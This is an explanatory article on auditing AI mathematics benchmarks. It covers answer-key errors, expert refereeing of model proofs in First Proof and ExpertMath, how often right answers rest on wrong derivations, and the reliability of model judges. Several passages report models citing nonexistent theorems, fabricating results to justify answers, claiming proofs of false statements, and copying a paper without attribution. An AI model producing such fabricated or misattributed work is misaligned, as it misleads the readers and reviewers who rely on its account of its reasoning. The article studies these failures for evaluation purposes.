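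Epoch raised the benchmark's version number to 1.1.4 after these repairs, and called the much larger revision in June version 2. Without version numbers, a reader who saw GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% next to Claude Fable 5's 87% could attribute the whole gap to model improvement. The builder has to run at least one older model on both versions to separate model improvement from the effect of the revision.

Models now do much of the searching for errors in audits like these, which creates a risk of bias if the same models are later tested on the corrected problems. A model is more likely to flag a key that contradicts its own answer than one that contradicts another model's. If human reviewers check only the flagged problems, the corrected benchmark may slightly favor the model that reviewed it. Auditors would reduce this bias by using models from several developers and having people check some unflagged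 problems too.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic fields, including mathematics. Its best-known audit covered chemistry and biology, not mathematics. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, concluded that about 29% of those questions had answers that were wrong or misleading in light of published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Like Epoch, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, and it released a smaller set of questions that had passed.

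Hasty reviewing may not fully explain that error rate, because FrontierMath's reviewers were supposed to verify correctness and its error rate was higher. The two rates measure slightly different things, though. FutureHouse compared answers with the literature, where studies can conflict and a question may have no settled answer. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong once the question is clear, so an auditor can settle a dispute by calculation or proof.

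For the same reason, the 29% figure can't be used to estimate the error rate of the exam's mathematics questions. That would require a random sample of those questions and independent solutions to each one.

Outside audits of this kind are becoming more organised. Epoch AI has started Benchmark Reviews to audit AI benchmarks and provide consistent information about their quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

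## Having mathematicians read the derivations

Even with a correct answer key and a reliable checker, someone has to read the derivation to find out whether the reasoning is valid. At research level, that usually means a mathematician from the same field. ExpertMath's reviewers compare a model's answer with the key, then read its solution. First Proof sets problems that need full proofs and uses a procedure closer to journal refereeing.

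### ExpertMath's two-step review

For each of the 70 original problems, Son and colleagues chose nine model-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect, for a total of 280 correct and 350 incorrect solutions.

They illustrate the result with the problem about the Coxeter group D₈, whose answer is 11,504. The problem uses an algebra with one basis element for each element of the group. The task is to add up the basis elements for certain group elements, called distinguished involutions, square the sum and add up the coefficients of the result. The sum is the algebra's identity element, so squaring doesn't change it. Each basis element in the sum has coefficient 1, so the answer is the number of distinguished involutions. Kazhdan–Lusztig theory divides the group into left cells, each containing exactly one distinguished involution, so a solver can count left cells instead.

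The expert and one of the models both reach 11,504 this way. Another model gets as far as the number of distinguished involutions but answers 170. According to Son and colleagues, it confused the number of left cells with the number of irreducible representations. These numbers differ, for example, for the group of permutations of three objects, which has four left cells but only three irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 2 and 1.

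But this confusion does not by itself explain 170, because D₈ has 100 irreducible representations. Each unordered pair of different partitions whose sizes add up to 8 gives one representation, and each pair of equal partitions gives two. There are 90 unequal pairs and 5 equal ones, so the total is 90 + 2 × 5 = 100. Confusing D₈ with the closely related group B₈ does not give 170 either, because B₈ has 185. The model must have made a further mistake, or the diagnosis is wrong. The solution is incorrect in either case, but a builder who wants to study how models fail should check the diagnoses too, for example by repeating the calculation with the supposed error to see whether it produces the submitted answer.

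The two correct solutions show a limit of the second step, reading the derivation. As Son and colleagues present them, both state without justification that D₈ has 11,504 left cells. A reviewer can follow the rest of the argument by reading, but has to look up or compute this number. If the reviewer accepts it because it matches the answer key, the second step adds no evidence about the hardest part of the solution.

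Son and colleagues do not report how many reviewers took part, whether two people read the same solution, or how often they disagreed. They also do not say how many solutions matched the key but failed the second step.

Son and colleagues also do not say which system wrote each solution or whether the reviewers knew. The models in their comparison table, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, all failed to solve the same 38 of the 70 problems, yet four correct model solutions to each of these problems would make 152. Such solutions probably came from GPT-5 Pro and Gemini DeepThink. Son and colleagues added these two stronger systems, which could search the web and run code, to make the solutions more varied.

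### First Proof's referees

First Proof began less formally. In February 2026 its organisers posted ten questions, let anyone work on them for a week, and then released their own solutions without grading the attempts. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish correctness without expert review.

The organisers arranged that review for the second batch, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. One expert refereed each human proof. First Proof then ran four AI systems itself, allowing 24 hours and no human help:

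- ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich
- the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA)
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, from OpenAI
- Momus, from Princeton.

ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and Momus are harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. The first two relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus was built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. The fortieth is missing because OpenAI's service repeatedly returned errors when ProofCouncil attempted the lattice theory problem.

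The problem authors suggested referees, and First Proof recruited three for each problem, 30 in all. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and assigned each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026. They wrote reports and recommended one of four grades, and the editorial board then chose a single verdict for each solution. The first two grades in the table count as passes.

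| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the strategy | 19 |

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field repairing the error or gap. If the referee was confident enough in the repair that there would be "no need to review their correction", the revision was minor. Otherwise it was major. The editors added that a correct and comprehensible proof had to be rated at least minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

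ExpertMath's PGL₂ solution would probably pass this test despite its missing step, since a specialist could supply the step in a few lines. A referee from a neighbouring field might be less sure and ask for major revisions. The test therefore depends on choosing referees who know which repairs are routine.

### Results of the second batch

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
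|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No solution | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
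| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cost of the run** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credited the best system with "six or seven" right answers. The seventh would be the lattice problem, where Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have succeeded without the technical failure. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 27 times the cost. The UCLA system cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and passed the same number. (Momus's cost is an estimate from its token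 counts, and its team reported technical faults that corrupted the run.)

The time a problem had taken its authors was a poor predictor of how well the systems did on it. The lattice problem had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. The metric geometry problem had taken its author about two weeks, at roughly a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it.

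Referees repeatedly found solutions that covered the routine parts of an argument in great detail and hurried over the hardest step. The matroid problem asks whether a certain symmetry extends from a smaller structure to a larger one. Its contributors had predicted that a sufficiently advanced system would have a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and the right map, but only a 40–50% chance of verifying that the map works. None of the four systems produced a passing verification. ChatGPT's solution covered easy material at length, then handled the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important works unrelated to the claim.

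More than half of the solutions had citation problems. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this, and anyone could have found the error by looking up the cited proposition.

Other errors took more expertise to find. The problem on stochastic differential equations is to prove or disprove that a random process has at most one invariant probability distribution, meaning one that does not change as the process runs. ChatGPT correctly concluded that it does, but its proof cited a result that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every starting point, and the missing cases were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have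 trouble isolating this error. A checker that compared only the conclusions, "prove" or "disprove", would have accepted the solution.

Quick tests sometimes saved a referee from reading further. Momus's solution to the metric geometry problem begins with two inequalities between quantities calculated from a pair of boxes. One referee imagined enlarging both boxes by a factor of c. This multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every scale.

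### Valid proofs that differ from the reference solution

The discrete probability problem shows why a referee can't simply compare a derivation with the author's. In this problem, some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is selected independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the selected total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

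The value p = 0.4 fails. With three equal weights, at least two must be selected for the total to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. The same three weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. The problem's contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, suspect that the property holds up to 1/3, but they could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect the question with an almost 40-year-old conjecture in combinatorics.

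ProofCouncil did not find that connection. It gave the counterexamples and proved the property for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for p = 2/k appeared to be new. The human proof covers every sufficiently small p, including values ProofCouncil's proof misses, but it does not cover some larger values that ProofCouncil's does, such as 2/7. Neither proof settles p = 0.3. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

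ChatGPT tried to prove the property for every p up to 1/3. It relied on two lemmas that are not in the sources it cited, and a slightly weaker version of one of them is an open conjecture. The referees rejected the solution. If the builder had put the suspected answer in a key, answer matching would probably have accepted ChatGPT's solution and rejected ProofCouncil's.

ProofCouncil's mathematics was correct in this example, but neither ProofCouncil nor the reference solution determined all the values of p. A benchmark builder who sets an open-ended problem should therefore decide before grading how much a solver has to prove. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their own system on these problems in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, they also counted a partial result as a pass.

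An answer key would have been little use on the algebraic combinatorics problem. The task was to find a family of objects whose number equals a certain coefficient. Three systems found three different families, all correct and all different from the human solution, though the referees found some of them contrived. A program could have compared the counts in small cases, but only a proof covers every case.

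### How much a solver may leave out

Published proofs omit routine steps and cite known theorems, so a referee cannot treat every omission as an error. ProofCouncil's solution to the matroid problem depended on a "fact" that it attributed to two sources. One source proves a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the missing argument and concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether this called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

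The claim was probably true, but the solution still failed because neither ProofCouncil nor anyone else had proved it. If a suitable theorem had existed and ProofCouncil had only cited the wrong paper for it, the repair would have been minor. A referee therefore has to search the literature as well as follow the argument.

Reviewers should also hold models and experts to the same standard. Son and colleagues classified it as an error when a model's solution rested a key claim on a named result without giving a derivation or conditions, yet they allowed experts' solutions to be sketches or pointers to the literature. An expert may well deserve more trust, but a reviewer who knows who wrote each solution could excuse a gap in an expert's and penalise the same gap in a model's.

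A correct proof can also violate scholarly standards. The discrete geometry problem is a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, published in 2025. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. Referees said a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this. Under First Proof's rules, the solution needed only minor revisions because its mathematics was correct.

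### What the referees know

Labelling solutions with animal names prevents referees from favouring a particular company or university. It could not remove a general bias for or against AI in the second batch, because the referees knew that every solution came from an AI system. A benchmark builder could test for this bias by including the human proof in the same format under another animal name. Adding a proof with a deliberate error would show how often referees miss such errors.

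First Proof's referees evidently knew the human solutions, since several reports compare a submission with the author's argument. One referee, apparently Schwartz himself, complained that a solution cited other papers but not his. Abouzaid and colleagues do not say whether referees read the human solution before or after forming an opinion.

Reading the reference solution first saves time because it shows where the difficulty lies. In the metric geometry problem, a referee could see that ProofCouncil had found some of Guth's ideas but not the most novel one. But a referee who has just read one proof may look for its steps in another and undervalue a different approach. ProofCouncil's proof about the stochastic process used a different argument from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. This is reassuring, but it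 is only one case. As a simple precaution, each referee can record a provisional grade before opening the reference solution, then note any change.

### Settling disagreements

The editors' summaries mention few disagreements between referees, and none over whether a solution should pass. One referee recommended minor revisions to ProofCouncil's computability solution, and the other called it essentially flawless. All three referees chose major revisions for ChatGPT's von Neumann algebra solution, though one placed it between that grade and rejection.

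This is good evidence that the pass mark was workable, but it doesn't measure how well independent referees agree. The referees worked in the same building and could ask one another mathematical questions, although the editors told them to make their own judgements. Some failures were also easy to judge. For example, Momus tried to prove false statements in both the computability and matroid problems.

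The editorial board made the final decisions in the second batch. That makes sense for disputes about grades, since the boundary between major revisions and rejection is partly a matter of convention. But a dispute about whether a lemma is true needs a proof or a counterexample. The referees gave an explicit counterexample to the main lemma in the UCLA system's solution to the probability problem, so the editors did not have to judge whether the lemma was true.

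### Separate scores in the third batch

In the second batch, "minor revisions" could mean a small mathematical error, bad citations or both. Referees graded the third batch at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October 2026, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long and the review was again double-blind.

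The new scores also allowed negative values, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues report that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that 0.5 or higher counted as correct. If a missing answer scores 0, a right one 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting an answer raises a system's expected score only when the answer has a more than 50% chance of being right. In the second batch, a weak attempt carried no penalty.

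ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Jiang and colleagues report that MerLean, another academic harness, solved four and Siege, a harness from Anthropic, solved three. Siege declined to answer five problems and failed to solve two of the five it answered. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. First Proof says ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous batch, but that comparison seems to credit it with the lattice problem, which it never answered.

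The separate scores showed weaknesses that a single grade would have hidden. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

Averaging referees' scores for correctness can hide an error. Suppose that two referees give a proof 1 and the third gives it −0.5 after finding a serious error. The average is 0.5, which would be enough to pass. If the third referee is right, the proof is wrong no matter how many others missed the error, so a benchmark builder should investigate such a disagreement before averaging the scores.

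### The time it takes

Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". First Proof has not published how many hours referees spent on each solution, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. If all 30 referees worked eight hours on both days of the Harvard meeting, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution. Each solution had two or three referees, so each report would have taken four to six hours. At $50 an hour, refereeing one solution would cost about $600, roughly fifty times the cost of producing one with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

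Poor writing accounts for some of this time. A referee who accepted the UCLA system's lattice proof still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because the technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Repairing a proof can take longer than judging it. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix ProofCouncil's solution to the von Neumann algebra problem.

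If two referees each spent five hours checking one derivation for each of the 338 problems in the corrected FrontierMath, the work would take 3,380 hours in total, and the benchmark's builder would have to repeat it for every new model.

A builder who already has a reliable answer key can save most of that time by reading a random sample of the solutions that match it. Reading forty solutions would take 400 hours at the same rate. If four of them had invalid derivations, the best estimate of the share of invalid derivations among all the matching solutions would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 24%.

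## How often a right answer rests on a wrong derivation

Studies that check the derivations behind right answers have found failure rates from under 10% to over 90%. Differences between models explain part of that range. The rates also depend on how easily a solver can reach the answers without a proof, and on how strictly graders treat incomplete derivations.

### Proofs and short answers to the same problem

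*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) pairs research-level proof problems with short questions that a program can grade. One problem is to find a formula for N(g), the number of different stable graphs with genus g and exactly three edges. A stable graph is a connected graph whose vertices carry whole-number labels, where a vertex may have the label 0 only if at least three edge-ends meet there. Its genus is the sum of its labels plus the number of its independent cycles. The short questions are to compute N(3), N(8) and N(10,000), which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276.

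In 2025, GPT-5 first worked out what form the formula for N(g) should take. A connected graph with three edges has at most four vertices, and the number of ways to divide a total among four vertices grows like the cube of the total. Because of the graphs' symmetries, the exact count also depends on g modulo 6. The formula therefore consists of six cubic polynomials, one for each remainder, with a separate value at g = 2. GPT-5 computed values of N(g) and fitted the polynomials to them. This computation was justified because four values determine a cubic, although fitting a formula to data usually proves nothing.

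Grok 4 also found a formula, but it left a long sum in the formula and gave an incomplete derivation that only briefly sketched the argument. The grader gave it 2 points out of 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's derivation was false. The model correctly computed N(2) = 2, N(3) = 9 and N(4) = 21, but then asserted that N(g) is quadratic. The quadratic through those three values gives 119 for N(8), which is only 5 too many, but about 250 million for N(10,000), which is 0.2% of the right number. If the only short question had asked for N(3), a program checking the answer would have given Gemini full marks despite its wrong formula.

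The benchmark has 77 problems, and 45 have both short questions and human grades for the proofs. Each problem's author graded the proofs from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written them. In results from 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the short questions for those 45 problems and gave complete proofs for 49% of all 77. The two percentages cover different sets of problems, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the gap between right answers and complete proofs. If GPT-5.4 had also completed 49% of the 45 proofs, at least about a third of its right answers would have lacked a complete proof.

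Schmitt and colleagues do not report how many right answers accompanied a failed proof. They give a correlation of 0.51 between the proof and short-question scores, so either score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch arises because a model answers the short questions after submitting its proof, with a fresh computing allowance, and can get them right by a different route.

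When several mathematicians graded the same solutions, they agreed 94% of the time on whether the end result was right, but only 67% of the time on whether the logic was incorrect. Sometimes the second mathematician did not know that a theorem the model had cited existed.

### Competition proofs with human judges

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured the failure rate more directly. They took 112 competition problems with short answers from MathArena and kept only model solutions with the right final answer, rerunning a model when necessary. Human judges decided whether each proof was valid. The 13 judges in the project had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They were told to allow some minor omissions.

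Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. They also write that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, which could refer to all the problems or only to the right answers. Depending on the reading, between 30% and 40% of o3's right answers had a failed derivation, compared with 8% or 9% of Gemini's.

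Mistakes by the judges could account for much of Gemini's figure. Two judges who read the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so each was wrong about 5% of the time if their errors were independent. If they failed 5% of valid proofs and passed 5% of invalid ones, a true failure rate of 3% would be measured as 8%, while o3's rate would hardly change. However, most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the true rates could also be higher than the measured ones.

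### Inequalities and stricter grading

The largest gaps come from Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. One of their training problems asks for the largest constant C such that

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real numbers a, b and c. If all three are 1/2, the left side is 3/√2, or about 2.12, and this is the answer. A solver who tried that point and stopped would have the right constant, but no reason to think that other values couldn't give a smaller sum. The missing part is short. Since √(x² + y²) is never less than (x + y)/√2, the left side is at least

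(a + 1 − b + b + 1 − c + c + 1 − a)/√2 = 3/√2.

The test set has 200 new problems by olympiad medallists. In 104 of them, the solver chooses the relation between two expressions from six options, so a random guess has one chance in six of being right. Models were prompted to give rigorous steps. One model judge checked the final answer, and four others looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and arithmetic errors. A solution passed only if all five judges accepted it.

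| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Many of these derivations were probably incomplete rather than false. The judges found logical gaps in 85% of all the models' solutions, including those with wrong answers, and arithmetic errors in only 7%. Requiring every judge's approval also causes more sound solutions to fail. If each of the four step judges wrongly objected to 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, together they would fail about 19%.

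The result for o3 is fairly close to the 30% to 40% that human judges found on other competition problems, so overly strict judging is less likely to explain the whole gap. However, Sheng and colleagues limited most runs to 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off many of o3's attempts before it reached an answer.

### Epoch AI's reviews of model reasoning

Experts have commented on how models reach right answers on FrontierMath, but their comments don't establish how often the derivations are wrong. Elliot Glazer's remark that shortcuts produced most of the early Tier 3 "solutions" comes closest. Later, in October 2025, Epoch AI published comments from Jonathan Novak, who wrote a Tier 4 problem that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved. Novak said that the model's approach was identical to the one he had in mind. He also said that essentially the same argument can compute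 a large class of limits in random matrix theory, including the one in his problem.

The mathematician Dan Romik gave Deep Think two problems of his own in the style of Tier 4. It solved one by recognising which known techniques applied and using them heuristically. That might fail as a proof, but FrontierMath scores only the final answer, so a reviewer who fails every unproved step is asking for more than the task required. A fairer test is whether there was good reason to trust the calculation. There was when GPT-5 fitted cubics to the stable-graph counts, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro's quadratic.

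Epoch AI also gave Deep Think two hard olympiad problems from 2024, ten times each. One was the snail problem, where all four right answers came with wrong reasoning. The other was to find the maximum number of different values a certain expression can take, which is 2. The model answered 1 in nine attempts. In the tenth it found an example with two values, but it fabricated a result to justify the upper bound. Across the 20 attempts, the model reached the right value five times and never had a valid derivation. Epoch AI chose these problems because researchers had already studied other models' attempts at them extensively. Two problems are too few to show how often right answers rest on wrong derivations in other problems.

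### Why IMO-Bench is weaker evidence

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level benchmarks. A version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad scored 80.0% on 400 short-answer problems and 65.7% on 30 advanced proof problems. Human experts graded the proofs. The paper's results table also includes four other models, which the team tested in August and September 2025.

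| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |

The 14-point difference between Deep Think's scores on short answers and advanced proofs does not show how many of its right answers had bad derivations, because the two sets contain different problems. On the basic proofs, the model scored 9 points higher than on the short answers. A short answer is also marked only right or wrong, while a proof can earn from 0 to 7 points, so the model's 65.7% on the advanced proofs is a share of points, not problems.

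Comparisons between models are more informative because every model faced the same two sets. Deep Think beat Grok 4 by 7 points on short answers and by 47 on advanced proofs, a contrast that the difficulty of the sets can't explain. Models with similar answer scores can evidently differ widely in their ability to write proofs.

The size of a model's gap between right answers and correct proofs may not carry over from one set of problems to another. On MathArena's problems, o3 was much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at proving the answers it got right. On IMO-Bench, o3 got fewer short answers right than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored slightly higher on the advanced proofs.

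### Newer models

On competition problems, the gap between short-answer and proof scores has nearly closed for the best models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, which covers results up to spring 2026, the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on its proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad and 97% on both AIME and HMMT, which are short-answer competitions. The olympiad problems differ from the short-answer ones, but a model that can prove nearly everything at this level should rarely reach a right answer through a wrong derivation. Other models still show a gap. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 78% on short-answer competitions and 47% on the olympiad proofs.

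Research-level results are less reassuring. For the BrokenArXiv test, the MathArena team altered statements from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 claimed to have a proof in 28% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 62% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 84%. Any proof of a false statement contains an error, so these models could still produce many false derivations. However, the models were asked to prove false statements, which doesn't happen with sound benchmark problems.

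GPT-6 Astra proved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch in October 2026, so proof-writing has also improved at research level. But those problems have no answer key, and the result does not show how many of the model's right answers on FrontierMath rest on flawed derivations.

### How much a right answer proves

Some mathematicians regard a right answer that is hard to guess as strong evidence of understanding. A model that gives the correct eleven- or twelve-digit number has almost certainly identified the right object and computed it. If it does this on dozens of unrelated problems, luck is not a plausible explanation. Novak's comments fit this view.

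Others object that checking only the answer can leave the decisive step untested. The inequality, the snail problem and the other olympiad problem all ask for a best possible value. A solver has to find something that achieves the value and then prove that nothing does better. The proof is often the hard part, but the final answer is the same whether or not the solver has completed it. Luong and colleagues similarly argue that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

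The disagreement depends largely on one number, which is the chance that an unsound derivation ends in the right answer. Call it h, and let s be the share of attempts with a sound derivation. If sound derivations always give the right answer, the share of right answers with an unsound derivation is

(1 − s)h / (s + (1 − s)h).

| Share of attempts that are sound (s) | Flawed share if h = 1% | Flawed share if h = 60% |
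|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 38% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 6% |

The first view is right if h is close to the chance of a blind guess, which FrontierMath's builders tried to keep below 1%. But flawed derivations are rarely blind guesses. In the inequality study, 92% of o1's attempts lacked a right answer, sound steps or both. Of those attempts, 59% still had the right answer, compared with 8.5% expected from random guessing. Solvers who skip a proof often try a natural example or extend a real pattern, and both methods tend to give true results.

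On FrontierMath, h probably lies between these two values, since the answers are much harder to reach by trying a symmetric case. Like other false accepts, right answers with flawed derivations matter less as models improve. Even with h at 60%, they make up only 6% of the right answers from a model whose derivations are sound 90% of the time. A builder can't assume a new model is that good from a high answer score, because the score could come from a high h instead of a high s.

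### Estimating the rate from a sample

For a given benchmark and model, a builder can estimate the rate from the random sample of matching solutions described earlier. The sample should contain only one solution per problem, because repeated attempts at the same problem often share the same flaw. The builder has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone reads the solutions. Readers can then record false derivations, incomplete derivations and justified computations separately, so that someone with a different standard can recalculate the rate.

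Suppose that 3 of 30 matching solutions are flawed. The estimate is 10%, but a sample this small leaves a wide range of possible rates. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate p for which the observed 10% is within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.10 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/30).

Solving this for p gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 26%. If the model matched the answer key on 90% of the problems, it would have both a right answer and a sound derivation on about 81% of them, with a 95% interval of 67% to 87%.

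If a builder finds no flaws in 30 solutions, the true rate could still be close to 10%. At a rate of 10%, the chance of drawing 30 sound solutions in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The table gives the number of solutions a builder would have to read, without finding a flaw, to rule out rates above a given level with 95% confidence. It assumes ten hours of reading per solution, as in the earlier estimate for FrontierMath.

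| Highest rate still plausible | Solutions read, none flawed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 590 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 1,490 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 hours |

These numbers assume a very large supply of matching solutions. On a small benchmark, the sample may include most of them, which reduces the uncertainty. Suppose a model matches the key on 42 of 43 problems, and readers check 30 of those 42 solutions and find no flaws. If three of the 42 were flawed, the chance that all three were among the 12 unread ones would be only 2%. The builder can therefore be fairly confident that at most two of the 42, or about 5%, are flawed. That limit applies only to these 42 solutions, not to the model's solutions to new problems of the same kind.

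Readers also miss flaws. If they notice only four in five, an observed rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 12.5%. Planting errors, as suggested earlier for First Proof's referees, would show what share of flaws the readers miss.

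## Using models and proof checkers to judge derivations

Checking a solution takes about ten hours of expert time, so few benchmark builders can have mathematicians read every derivation. Some instead use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the solution. Others require a proof in Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Lean is far more reliable than a model judge, which often grades incorrectly. But Lean can check only what someone has managed to write in its language, while a model judge can grade almost any written solution.

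### Grading without a reference solution

A model judge that receives the reference solution can look for the steps that the problem's author considered essential. Without the reference solution, the judge has to work out the mathematics itself, and it may not be able to solve research-level problems.

Son and colleagues used ExpertMath to test judges that had no reference solutions. They gave the judge a problem and one proposed solution, told it to work through the problem first, and asked for a score from 1 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct and rigorous). They repeated this 64 times for each solution.

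They used AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well the scores separated correct solutions from wrong ones. For one problem, the AUC is an average over all pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. A pair counts as 1 if the correct solution has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give about 50% and a perfect judge 100%.

For example, suppose four correct solutions score 9, 7, 7 and 4, and five wrong ones score 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2. The 9 is higher than all five wrong scores. Each 7 is higher than three and ties with one, which counts as half, and the 4 is higher than two. The total is 5 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 2 = 14 out of 20 pairs, an AUC of 70%.

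OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did about this well as a judge, with an AUC of 71.4%. It scored the average correct solution above the average wrong one for 81% of the problems, but it scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one for only 49%.

Son and colleagues attribute this to style, since experts write tersely and model judges tend to score long, conventionally formatted answers higher. The grading instructions probably contributed too, because they treated high-level arguments as insufficient unless explicitly justified. By that standard, the three-sentence solution to the Auslander–Reiten item deserves a low score. Rewording the instructions made little difference, however, as two other grading prompts produced almost the same ranking of solutions, with correlations above 0.9.

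Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its average for the problem. GPT-5 Pro labelled the errors, and a doctoral student in mathematics confirmed the labels. 80 of the solutions (71%) skipped steps that a reader would need, and 77 (69%) contained false reasoning, so at least 45 had both faults. One wrong solution from their study includes the false claim that every tree on the vertices 1 to n comes from a tree on 1 to n − 1 by adding vertex n in one of two ways, both of which give it one or two neighbours. The tree in which vertex 4 is joined to 1, 2 and 3 is a counterexample, because vertex 4 has three neighbours.

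### Scoring a solution by how much it helps

The 112 solutions were ones that a different scoring method had ranked low, so they do not represent all of the judge's mistakes. Son and colleagues call this method *Consequence-Based Utility*. It rests on the idea that a correct solution should help a solver with similar problems more than a wrong one does. It works as follows:

1. An expert writes one or two questions related to the original problem, with known answers.
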